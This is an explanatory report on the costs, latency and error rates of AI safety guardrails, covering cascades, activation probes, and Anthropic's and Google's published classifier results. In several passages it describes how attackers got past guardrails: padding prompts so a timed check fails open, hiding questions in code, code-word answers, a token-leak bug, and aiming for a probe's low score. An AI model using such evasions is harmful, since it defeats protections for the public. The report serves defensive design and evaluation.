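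Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which fails if attackers share a jailbreak. Another is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't address well-funded groups.

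The red team's motivation matters too, since members who own shares in the developer would gain if the assistant passed. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying members for successful attacks and giving them no stake in the release. They also warn that overly cautious evaluations that keep "crying wolf" would burden developers unnecessarily.

### Prices or limits

Pricing has a clear advantage when harms are common and fall mostly on the company. In the worked example, GPT-5-mini's 185 misses per million requests would meet a limit of 190 but not one of 180. Under the stricter limit, the company would have to use GPT-5.2, which would more than double its costs before counting misses. Such a small change in the limit shouldn't have such a large effect. With prices, the company can see that GPT-5.2 costs about $57 for each extra attack it stops, and decide whether that is worthwhile. Pricing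 also gives the company a reason to keep improving, which a limit doesn't do once the company meets it.

The main argument for limits is that higher revenue can't justify more harm to other people. In the example, raising the price of a false block from $0.05 to $1 raises the cost per miss at which GPT-5.2 becomes the better choice from $57 to $932. A company with more valuable customers would therefore let through more attacks, even if those attacks hurt the same people. That may be acceptable when the company bears the loss, but it is hard to defend when strangers do. A regulator can also check whether a company has stayed within a definite limit.

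A company can use both, setting limits for the most serious categories and using prices to choose among the guardrails that meet them. It needs a test large enough to detect when a guardrail exceeds a limit. GPT-5.2 missed 1 of the 100 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *BELLS-O*, but with so few requests, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a guardrail misses fewer than 1% of such requests, the company would have to test about 300 of them without a miss.

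## The delay and running cost a guardrail adds

A guardrail that stays within a company's limit on misses still has to be fast and cheap enough to check every request. Benchmarks usually give one delay and one cost for each guardrail, but the delay and cost a company sees also depend on where it puts the check, how long its users' texts are and how busy its service is.

### One request through a guarded chatbot

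Suppose a chatbot starts its reply 0.5 seconds after a request arrives and finishes at 6.5 seconds. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-8B took 0.19 seconds to check a request and 0.13 seconds to check an answer, while GPT-5.2 took 1.04 and 1.12 seconds. The table shows when the first words would reach the user, assuming a short passage takes as long to check as a whole answer.

| Where the check runs | First words with Qwen3Guard-8B | First words with GPT-5.2 | What the user can see before a verdict |
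|---|---|---|---|
| On the request, before the model starts | 0.69 s | 1.54 s | Nothing |
| On the request, beside the model, holding the reply back | 0.50 s | 1.04 s | Nothing |
| On the request, beside the model, showing the reply at once | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | About half a second of the reply with GPT-5.2 |
| On the reply, one second of text at a time | 1.63 s | 2.62 s | Earlier passages that passed |
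| On the whole reply, before showing it | 6.63 s | 7.62 s | Nothing |
| On the whole reply, after showing it | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | The whole reply |

A guardrail check that runs in parallel with the model adds delay only if it takes longer than the model takes to start responding, so Qwen3Guard-8B adds none here. Running the check in parallel is riskier with an agent, because the model may send an email or delete a file before the check finishes.

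Holding back the whole reply until the guardrail has checked it is slow, even with a very fast guardrail. The user waits more than six seconds longer for the first words, and the check takes only 0.13 seconds of that. The rest is the time the model takes to write the reply, when the user would normally already be reading.

Checking the reply in passages shortens the wait, but GPT-5.2 takes 1.12 seconds to check each second of text, so if the checks run one after another, they fall further behind with every passage. The sixth and last passage would appear at 8.2 seconds instead of 7.6. Harm may also become clear only from several passages together, after the user has read the first ones. To catch this, each check has to reread the whole reply so far. With *n* equal passages, the guardrail then reads (*n* + 1)/2 times as much text as in a single check, or 3.5 times for six passages.

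A check that runs after the user has seen the reply can't prevent that reply from doing harm. The software can remove the text from the screen, but the user may have copied it. The check is still useful for finding accounts to ban or for measuring how often harmful answers reach users.

### Why an average delay misleads

In *BELLS-O*, PIGuard's delay averages 0.21 seconds. It is about 0.03 seconds on five datasets and 1.1 seconds on In-the-Wild, the one with long prompts. The 0.21-second average weights the datasets equally, but In-the-Wild supplies only about 6% of the prompts, so the average per prompt would be about 0.10 seconds. The running cost also depends on the mix of prompts. PIGuard costs $0.066 per 1,000 prompts over all six datasets, but $0.019 over the two prompt-injection datasets.

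A company therefore needs to know how long its own texts are. If 2% of them were as long as those in In-the-Wild, PIGuard would take about 0.05 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of about 0.03 seconds. If 10% were that long, the average would be about 0.14 seconds and the 95th percentile about 1.1 seconds. One user in ten would then wait more than a second, even though the average would have risen by less than a tenth of a second.

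*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares classifiers by their median, 95th and 99th percentile delays, measured from request to response, and treats the acceptable delay as a fixed limit for each request. This approach also suits guardrails, although the paper tests it on tasks such as sorting news articles and film reviews. The main tables in *BELLS-O* give only average delays, so a company with a fixed limit has to time its shortlisted guardrails itself.

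A company should time guardrails from its own servers, because the network can take longer than the check itself. Waibl and colleagues warn that their absolute times don't carry over to other setups, and their times for local guardrails leave out network delay. If a company ran PIGuard on a machine with a network round trip of 0.05 seconds, a short check would take 0.08 seconds instead of 0.03.

Small differences in delay between local guardrails may come from the software around them. Qwen3Guard-8B and Qwen3Guard-0.6B both took 0.19 seconds on requests, but took 0.13 and 0.05 seconds respectively on answers, which are longer. The 0.6B model has less than a tenth of the parameters and should be faster on both, so fixed overhead probably accounts for much of the 0.19 seconds.

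### Batching and the price of an idle processor

A million checks with Qwen3Guard-8B cost $129 when run one at a time and $4 when run in large batches. A little of the saving comes from cheaper hardware, since Waibl and colleagues ran the batches on an older processor that rents for $1.50 an hour instead of $2.39.

Most of it comes from sharing work. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read all of the model's parameters from memory, and it can use one reading for many requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for the time that one such step takes:

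$$\text{time per step} = \max\left(\frac{kN}{W},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *k* is the number of bytes each one occupies, and *b* is the number of requests in the batch. The processor reads *W* bytes and does *C* calculations per second. The first term is the time to read the parameters, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The processor does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

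A model with 8 billion parameters of 2 bytes each might run on a processor that reads 2 trillion bytes and does 600 trillion calculations per second. Reading the parameters then takes 8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one request takes about 0.027 milliseconds. The processor could therefore serve a batch of 300 requests in the time it needs for one. A larger batch makes everyone wait longer without reducing the cost per request.

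Guardrails save less than this because they mostly read text and write very little. A processor can work on all the words in a text at once, so a single long text already keeps it busy. This probably explains why batching made Qwen3Guard-8B about 30 times cheaper on short requests but only 8 times cheaper on the longer answers.

The $4 price is also unavailable for much live traffic. The batches held 512 requests, and each request took 10.3 milliseconds of processor time on average, so a full batch took about 5 seconds, a delay that someone waiting for a chatbot would notice. Smaller batches are quicker, but the requests still have to arrive close together. A service with a million requests a day receives about 12 a second, so it can gather only two or three in a fifth of a second. Full batches suit work that nobody is waiting for, such as scanning yesterday's conversations or checking a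 document library before an agent uses it.

The $129 price has the opposite problem, because it assumes a processor that is never idle. At 0.19 seconds per check, one processor can handle about 455,000 requests a day. If requests arrive at random and each check takes *s* seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check starts:

$$\frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

The load *ρ* is the fraction of time the processor is busy. The average wait is about 0.1 seconds at half load and nearly 0.9 seconds at 90%, and it grows without limit as the load approaches 100%. A live service that checks one request at a time therefore has to leave some capacity unused to keep waits short. At half load, a million checks cost $258.

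Whether a company saves money by running its own guardrail depends mainly on volume. Renting the newer processor around the clock costs about $57 a day, however many requests arrive. That works out to more than $5,700 per million checks at 10,000 requests a day, but $57 per million at a million requests a day, provided that the processor can handle enough requests together to keep up.

Checking a million inputs through an API costs about $493 with GPT-5.2, $64 with gpt-oss-120b and $29 with Ministral 3B, at any volume. At these prices, renting a processor becomes cheaper than GPT-5.2 at about 116,000 requests a day, cheaper than gpt-oss-120b at about 900,000, and cheaper than Ministral 3B at about 2 million. If a company needs a second processor for busy hours or breakdowns, those break-even volumes double.

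### Guardrails that reason before answering

Some guardrails write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can improve accuracy but takes time. GuardReasoner-8B writes about 269 tokens of reasoning for each check. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail to do this reasoning without writing it down.

RealGuard starts from a trained GuardReasoner model and learns to judge whether a request is harmful, whether the response refuses it, and whether the response is harmful. Training replaces the written reasoning for one judgment at a time with rounds in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself as the next input. After each round, the model estimates the probability that the reasoning is complete. It stops when that probability passes a threshold or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The 8B version needs only 1.6 rounds on average.

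| Guardrail | How it decides | Average F1 | Time to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | Writes reasoning first | 83.95 | 792 ms |
| RealGuard-8B | Reasons without writing | 84.91 | 56.8 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | Answers directly | 84.50 | 63.6 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, loose | Answers directly | 84.52 | 54.3 ms |
| ThinkGuard-8B | Answers, then can explain | 78.55 | 37.5 ms |

Liu and colleagues timed these systems in batches of eight, so the times aren't comparable with those in *BELLS-O*. RealGuard is about 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate, which makes written reasoning hard to justify for routine checks. RealGuard has a much smaller advantage over ordinary classifiers such as Qwen3Guard-4B, which answers directly, takes slightly less time and scores only 0.4 points lower. On requests alone, Qwen3Guard-4B scores 83.7 and RealGuard 82.8.

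These scores are for Qwen3Guard's loose mode, which treats "controversial" text as safe. In *BELLS-O*, strict mode caught far more harmful requests without flagging any harmless ones, so a company can't assume one setting is better everywhere. F1 also doesn't measure how well RealGuard works when false alarms must be rare, and *Reasoning's Razor* found that reasoning could hurt performance in that case.

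A written explanation of why a request was flagged is useful when a customer appeals or a reviewer asks. RealGuard generates these explanations on demand with a separate small model, which adds about 245 milliseconds. A language model acting as judge rated up to 87.7% of them acceptable. This rating measures how reasonable the explanations sound, so an acceptable one may still not give the actual reason for the verdict.

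The delays *BELLS-O* reports for general models also depend on the models' reasoning settings. Waibl and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level wherever they could, to limit delay and cost. A company that uses more reasoning should expect longer delays and higher costs than the benchmark reports.

### Reading the main model's activations

A faster method reuses calculations the main model already performs. As the model reads a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a small classifier called a *probe* turns them into a score. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, puts the added time at about 4 milliseconds.

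The simplest probe in the study finds a direction by subtracting the average activations for 100 harmless prompts from the average for 100 harmful ones. A new prompt scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction. A better version starts from the same direction and adjusts it so that harmful examples outscore harmless ones as often as possible.

Across 12 small models, the adjusted probe had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. On the same prompts and at the same false-positive rate, WildGuard caught 99.6%, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%, and the 9B version of ShieldGemma caught 30.4%. In four instruction-tuned models, putting prompts in the usual chat format and reading the activations at the last token raised the probe's average detection rate to 90.8%. A probe can approach the detection rate of some dedicated guardrails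 with very little extra delay, at least on plainly worded English prompts. Llorente-Saguer didn't test it on jailbreaks and considers them the most likely way to defeat it.

A company using a probe also needs access to the model's activations, which ordinary APIs don't provide, and it may need to refit the probe when the model changes. On Gemma 3 at the 1% setting, a probe fitted before the model's instruction training caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts after that training, while a newly fitted one caught 75.1%. Probes can be used alone or as the low-compute first stage of a cascade.

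### Delay in an agent's job

If an agent stops for a check at each of 40 steps, checks that take 0.19 seconds each add 7.6 seconds to the job. At 1.25 seconds each, GPT-5.2's average in the jailbreak and injection tests, they add 50 seconds. A probe that adds 4 milliseconds per step would add 0.16 seconds in total.

Slow checks also matter more over a long job. If delays occur independently at each step, a delay that affects one in a hundred chatbot requests would affect about one in three 40-step jobs.

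The text to check may grow as well. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, checking only the new text means reading 40,000 tokens over the job's 40 steps, while rereading the whole history each time means reading 820,000. At GPT-5.2's list price of $1.75 per million input tokens, rereading raises the cost of input from $0.07 to about $1.44 per job. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but Waibl and colleagues did not turn on those discounts.

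A company can avoid much of the waiting by pausing the agent for a check only before actions that are hard to undo. If five of the 40 steps send messages, spend money or change files, and the other checks run while the agent continues, GPT-5.2 adds about 6 seconds instead of 50. The agent may read a malicious page before the guardrail flags it, but the software can still stop the agent before it takes one of those actions.

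### What delay does to users

The earlier worked example priced delay at $1 a minute, based on a wage. That makes sense when a company pays the person who is waiting. For a consumer product, the company loses money only if delay makes people use the product less.

Some of the best-known evidence on how delay affects use comes from web search. *Speed Matters* (2009), by Jake Brutlag of Google, describes experiments that slowed search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds for some users. Those users made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches, and the effect grew the longer they were exposed to the delay.

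If a company loses 0.6% of its requests to a 0.4-second delay and each lost request is worth $0.05, delay costs it about $0.00075 per second, less than a twentieth of the wage-based price of $1 a minute. In the comparison of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, the break-even prices of a miss would then be about $5.70 and $59, compared with $24 and $112 at the wage-based price and $4.79 and $57 if delay cost nothing. On this evidence, a consumer company could almost ignore the difference in delay between the two models.

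That conclusion depends on people reacting to a slow chatbot in 2026 as they reacted to slow search results in 2009. They might be more patient, since they already wait several seconds for an answer, or less patient if a competitor answers sooner. The calculation also depends on each further second doing as much damage as the first. Before buying a guardrail, a company can measure the effect by adding a short delay for a random group of users and comparing how much they use the product with how much other users do over several weeks.

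### When no verdict arrives

A check can fail because the network is slow, the provider is down or the reply is unusable. In *BELLS-O*, gpt-oss-20b returned a verdict on an average of 1,124 of the 1,400 input prompts. The company has to decide in advance whether its software lets a request through when the check fails (*failing open*) or blocks it (*failing closed*).

The choice can change a guardrail's error rates considerably. On the in-house jailbreak set, gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 1,294 of the 5,507 harmful prompts and 64 of the 899 harmless ones. From those counts and the published rates, its performance under each policy would be:

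| Requests without a verdict | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the rates | 70.0% | 6.1% |
| Let through | 53.6% | 5.7% |
| Stopped | 77.0% | 12.8% |

The benchmark leaves out written refusals, which no live service can do. Waibl and colleagues found that, across all the jailbreak sets, counting these refusals as flags would erase gpt-oss-20b's advantage over gpt-oss-120b in false positives.

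A general model's provider may also run its own safety system, which can stop the model before it gives a verdict. The benchmark counts these stops as flags, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a false-positive rate of 14.4% on jailbreaks. Without the stopped responses, the rate is 3.5%. A company's software needs to recognize such a stop rather than treat it as an ordinary error.

The threshold rule from the expected-cost calculation also applies to missing verdicts. At the earlier costs of $20 for a miss and $0.05 for a false block, the threshold is about a 0.25% chance of harm. Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful. If checks fail at random, a request without a verdict also has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the company should let it through. But gpt-oss-20b failed 3.3 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. At that ratio, the chance rises to about 0.33%, which is above the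 threshold, so the company should stop the request.

Attackers can cause some failures deliberately. If a company gives PIGuard half a second to check a request and lets the request through when time runs out, someone could get past it by padding a prompt until the check takes too long. Limiting request length or allowing more time for longer requests reduces this risk. Retrying may help after a network fault, but a model that refused to classify a text will probably refuse again.

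Failing closed, which means blocking every request while the guardrail is down, is expensive. A service with a million requests a day receives about 42,000 in an hour. At the same prices and base rate, blocking them all costs about $2,080, while letting them through costs about $830 in missed attacks, or less if the guardrail would have missed some of them anyway. A small local guardrail kept as a backup could avoid much of either loss. A missed attack may cost far more than $20 when an agent is about to transfer money, so the company could block those actions during an outage and still allow ordinary conversations.

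## Combining cheap and expensive guardrails

A company with one fast guardrail and one accurate guardrail can run both on every request, or use the fast one to decide which requests the accurate one should check.

### When either flag blocks and when both must agree

Suppose guardrail A catches 80% of harmful requests, flags 2% of harmless ones, takes 0.1 seconds and costs $0.10 per 1,000 checks. Guardrail B catches 90%, flags 1%, takes one second and costs $1.00 per 1,000.

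If the company blocks a request when either guardrail flags it, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a request that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the second, the combined rates are

$$D = 1-(1-D_A)(1-D_B) \qquad F = 1-(1-F_A)(1-F_B)$$

If the company blocks only when both guardrails flag a request, the rates are

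$$D = D_A D_B \qquad F = F_A F_B$$

The two rules also differ in delay and cost. If a flag from either guardrail blocks a request, a harmless request has to wait until both have cleared it. Running them side by side takes as long as the slower one and costs as much as both together. If a request is blocked only when both flag it, the company can run A first and send B only the 2% or so of requests that A flags.

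| Arrangement | Detection | False positives | Average delay | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 2.0% | 0.10 s | $0.10 |
| B alone | 90% | 1.0% | 1.00 s | $1.00 |
| Either flag blocks | 98% | 2.98% | 1.00 s | $1.10 |
| Both must agree | 72% | 0.02% | 0.12 s | $0.12 |

Suppose that 0.1% of requests are harmful, a false block costs $0.05 and delay costs nothing. Blocking only when both A and B flag a request is then cheapest if a miss costs between about $0.18 and $7.60. Using B alone is cheapest between about $7.60 and $14, and blocking when either flags a request is cheapest above that. Using A alone is never cheapest.

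### Errors that overlap

The same arithmetic makes a long row of checks look very damaging. If five checks each flag 10% of harmless requests and any flag blocks, the share of harmless traffic they block is

$$1-(1-0.10)^5 \approx 41\%$$

This is correct only if the errors are independent. Together, the five checks would block 10% of harmless requests if they all flagged the same ones, and 50% if no two flagged the same one.

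Guardrails probably flag many of the same harmless requests, because certain kinds of harmless text tend to trigger all of them. Suppose a company uses five checks, 20% of harmless requests contain alarming words, and each check flags 42% of those and 2% of the rest. Each check has a false-positive rate of 10%, but together the five block about 26% of harmless requests. A company can find its own figure by running all five on the same harmless texts and counting how many get at least one flag.

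Overlap also reduces the benefit of a second check. If *m* is each guardrail's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a harmful request is

$$m_A m_B + \rho\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 8% of harmful requests get past both A and B, instead of 2%. Blocking on either flag then catches 92%, only two percentage points more than B alone. The same formula applies to false positives. If their correlation is also 0.5, both guardrails flag the same 0.72% of harmless requests instead of 0.02%, so requiring both flags removes far fewer false blocks than you would expect from multiplying the two false positive rates.

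Blocking on either flag now catches fewer harmful requests, but it also blocks fewer harmless ones, 2.3% instead of 3.0%. The second check is still worth less than before, so a miss has to cost about $37 instead of $14 before blocking on either flag beats using B alone.

### How a cascade saves money

In a *cascade*, a cheap guardrail checks everything and passes what it flags to a costlier one, which makes the final decision. If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂ and the first passes on a share *q* of the traffic, the average cost is

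$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

If the second check costs ten times as much as the first and the first sends it 5% of requests, the total cost is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 times that of the first check alone. Running both checks on every request would cost 11 times as much as the first alone. Average delay follows the same formula, but requests sent to the second check have to wait for both.

The first stage can have many false positives because its flags don't block anyone. A mistaken flag costs the company one extra check, and the user usually notices only a short delay. The first stage should therefore pass on a request whenever the harm the second check might prevent is worth more than that check and its possible false block. If *p* is the chance that the request is harmful and delay is free, the condition is

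$$p\,D_2 M > c_2 + (1-p)F_2 B$$

If a miss costs $20 and a false block costs $0.05, as before, the first stage should send to B, the second stage, any request with more than about a 1-in-12,000 chance of being harmful. If the first stage blocked requests itself, the threshold should be about 1 in 400.

Misses at the first stage are much more serious, because those requests never reach the second stage. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful requests, the cascade can't catch more than 95%, even if the second stage is perfect. If the second stage catches 90% and the errors are independent, the cascade catches 85.5%.

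Overlapping errors help when a company uses the first stage only to save money. If the second stage would have missed everything that the first stage missed, the cascade still catches 90%, so adding the first stage doesn't reduce detection. A company that wants each guardrail to catch attacks the other misses needs them to make different errors.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has published costs and error rates for several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a guardrail system meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These results show how the trade-offs turned out in practice. The system's developers write a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and forbid, and language models generate training examples from it.

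In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two classifiers, either of which could block a response. One read the user's input. The other scored the model's answer at every token and stopped it as soon as the score passed a threshold.

They measured what each layer added on a sample of attacks from people trying to break an early prototype. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against a model that had only its own safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two layers. A company adding a second guardrail needs this kind of figure, because a detection rate measured on all attacks includes those that the first guardrail already catches.

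183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the prototype, and none found a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one method that would get answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product.

The researchers then built a version with smaller classifiers, more examples of permitted text and new thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked about 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes this increase as not statistically significant.

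The 3,000 hours of attacks therefore tested a different system from the one that showed the small increase in refusals. Anthropic later opened a demonstration to the public for a week. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on their attempts. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

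### From separate classifiers to probes

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weaknesses of using separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through a long piece of computer code so that the input classifier didn't flag it. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the output classifier classified the answer as harmless.

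The researchers replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. This made both tricks harder, but it used 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model had to read the answers.

They then built a cascade to reduce the cost. The first stage cost about a third as much as the second and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. They also used a newer model for the second stage.

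The first stage of the final version is a probe on the main model's activations, which adds very little computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which runs a separate classifier and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. Unlike the two rules at the start of this section, this lets a very confident score outweigh a doubtful one.

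The combination worked well partly because the probe and the classifier made fewer of the same errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two classifiers, even though the probe cost far less to run.

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes training difficult. A label for a whole exchange doesn't show where the harm begins, and a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the places where the probe gave the highest harm scores, so that it wasn't penalized for rating a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't cause a flag.

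The table shows all four versions. An attack counts as serious if it got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious attacks found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
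| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

### Making the published figures comparable

The table gives costs relative to the separate classifiers, so 3.5 means that the final version costs 3.5% as much as they do, not that it adds 3.5% to the cost of running Claude. If the separate classifiers added 23.7% to that cost, as in 2025, the final version would add about 0.8%. This is close to the figure in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports roughly 1% extra computing for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

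The advertised fortyfold reduction in compute compares the final version with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any classifier in the table. Compared with the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

A newer model accounts for much of the saving. The two-stage cascade costs 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of three to the new second-stage model alone. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade. A company that adds a cascade without changing its models should expect to save less.

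The cascade formula does explain the last step well. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's cost of 27.8, or roughly 21. The second stage cost about three times as much per exchange, so running it on all traffic would have cost about 64. Running it on 5.5% of traffic costs 3.5, which equals the published figure for the whole system and leaves almost nothing for the probe's cost.

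Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. The drop is only 32% when compared with the separate classifiers in the table, which refused 0.073%. The final version also refuses more than the two versions before it. These rates cover all refused traffic, so they may include some requests that the system was right to refuse.

Moving from the two-stage cascade to the final version therefore saved compute but added about 140 refusals per million requests. If an answer from the main model costs one cent and the separate classifiers add 23.7% to that, the saving is about $576 per million requests. Even if all the extra refusals are mistakes and the final version stops no more attacks than the cascade, the change pays for itself as long as each extra refusal costs less than about $4.

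The testers found too few serious attacks to be sure that the final version stops more of them than the separate classifiers do. They found 0.005 per 1,000 queries against the final version and 0.019 against the separate classifiers. If the two were equally hard to break, a difference at least this large in the final version's favor would still occur about 15% of the time.

The tests also differed between versions. The versions protected different Claude models, and testers of the last two were given sample questions with scoring guides, offered larger prizes and assigned a partly new set of target questions. The refusal rates for the first three versions come from their first week in use. The final version ran in shadow mode for a month, recording verdicts without acting on them.

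Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak that made the final version give at least half the detail an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic built these systems, set the test questions and decided what counted as a serious attack, so the table is better evidence of how its own versions compare than of how they would rank against other companies' guardrails.

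The testing also exposed a fault that no classifier score would have shown. During the attacks on the early prototype, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it, which for a while looked like a universal jailbreak.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has reported similar work on Gemini, including error rates for each type of request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because requests for help with legitimate security work look much the same.

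The table compares a simple probe, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt asking it to classify the request.

| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
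| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. It was trained on short prompts, and in prompts of up to a million tokens, a few harmful sentences hardly changed the average. The selected probe instead scores every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

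Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Flash, using two thresholds. The probe clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and leaves the rest to Flash. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, the probe can flag a request on its own. This avoids running Flash on obvious attacks, but it also means Flash can't correct the probe's false positives when their scores are very high.

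To set the thresholds, they start by sending every labeled example to Flash. They then move examples to the probe from either end of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per Flash call saved. They continue until the probe handles everything, which gives the lowest error available at each cost. Any company with labeled examples and scores from its first guardrail could do the same.

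The best combination of the probe and Flash sent about 8% of requests to Flash and had a lower overall error than either alone. This is possible because the two make different mistakes. The probe misses fewer known jailbreaks, while Flash does better on long conversations and attacks rewritten as stories. However, the error ranges are wide and overlap for most of the settings compared.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. By the formula above, sending 8% of requests to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The cheaper cascade must therefore send fewer than 8% of requests to Flash, unless the requests it sends are much shorter than average.

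"Overall error" also depends on the researchers' priorities. They weight the false-positive rate on a set of ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate on a set of attacks. A company with other priorities might prefer different thresholds or a different probe.

A more expensive second stage didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of short attacks, while Flash missed 8.6%, and cascades using Flash did better than those using Pro at every cost level.

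Google has used these findings in probes that now monitor Gemini for its users, but the error rates come from test sets. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defense. Such an attacker may only need a low score from the probe to get through a cascade, because requests that the probe clears never reach Flash.

### When one large model is better

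Zellinger and Thomson are less favorable to cascades. They gave hard mathematics questions to a smaller model, which answered when it was confident and otherwise passed the question to Qwen3 235B, a larger reasoning model. When delay cost nothing, sending every question to Qwen3 was usually better once an error cost more than $0.10. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 a minute, and to $1,000 when waiting cost $10 a minute, because the cascade avoided many slow answers.

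Their formula for a cascade's error rate shows what the first model has to do well:

$$e = (1-q)\,e_1 + q\,e_2 + \text{Cov}(\text{pass}, \text{error}_2) - \text{Cov}(\text{pass}, \text{error}_1)$$

The first two terms give the error rate if the small model passed questions to the large one at random. The last term measures how well the small model picks out the questions it would get wrong. Suppose the small model is wrong on 30% of questions, the large one is wrong on 10%, and the small one passes on 40% of questions. Choosing those at random would give an error rate of 22%. If the small model instead passes on five-sixths of the questions it would get wrong, and 70% of the large model's errors fall on the questions it is passed, the error rate drops to 12%, which is still higher than the large model's 10% on its own.

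The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as its first model did much better than the others, beating Qwen3 alone in most of the cases tested, including some where an error cost as much as $10,000. Llama solved problems poorly but was unusually good at judging whether its own answers were right. It also graded the answers in the experiment, which could have exaggerated this advantage, although Zellinger and Thomson think the effect was small. A company choosing a first-stage guardrail should likewise care less about its overall accuracy than about how rarely it clears an attack that the second stage would have caught.

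The $0.10 figure doesn't apply to guardrails, because so few requests are harmful. Suppose a first stage costs $0.10 per 1,000 checks and flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which then go to guardrail B. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, errors are independent and delay costs nothing, the cascade costs about $1,324 less per million requests than B alone, before counting misses. It also misses 45 more harmful requests, so B alone is the better choice if a miss costs more than about $29.

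| Change to the example | Miss price above which B alone is better |
|---|---|
| None | $29 |
| 1% of requests are harmful | $2.90 |
| First stage catches 99% and passes on 20% of harmless requests | $122 |
| Delay costs $1 a minute | $344 |
| B would have missed the same attacks as the first stage | Never |

A cascade is most useful when harmful requests are rare and the second check is slow or expensive. A company that assigns a high cost to misses can still use one if the first stage sends more traffic to the second. If harmful requests are common, or the first stage often clears attacks that the second would catch, running the second guardrail on everything is usually cheaper overall.

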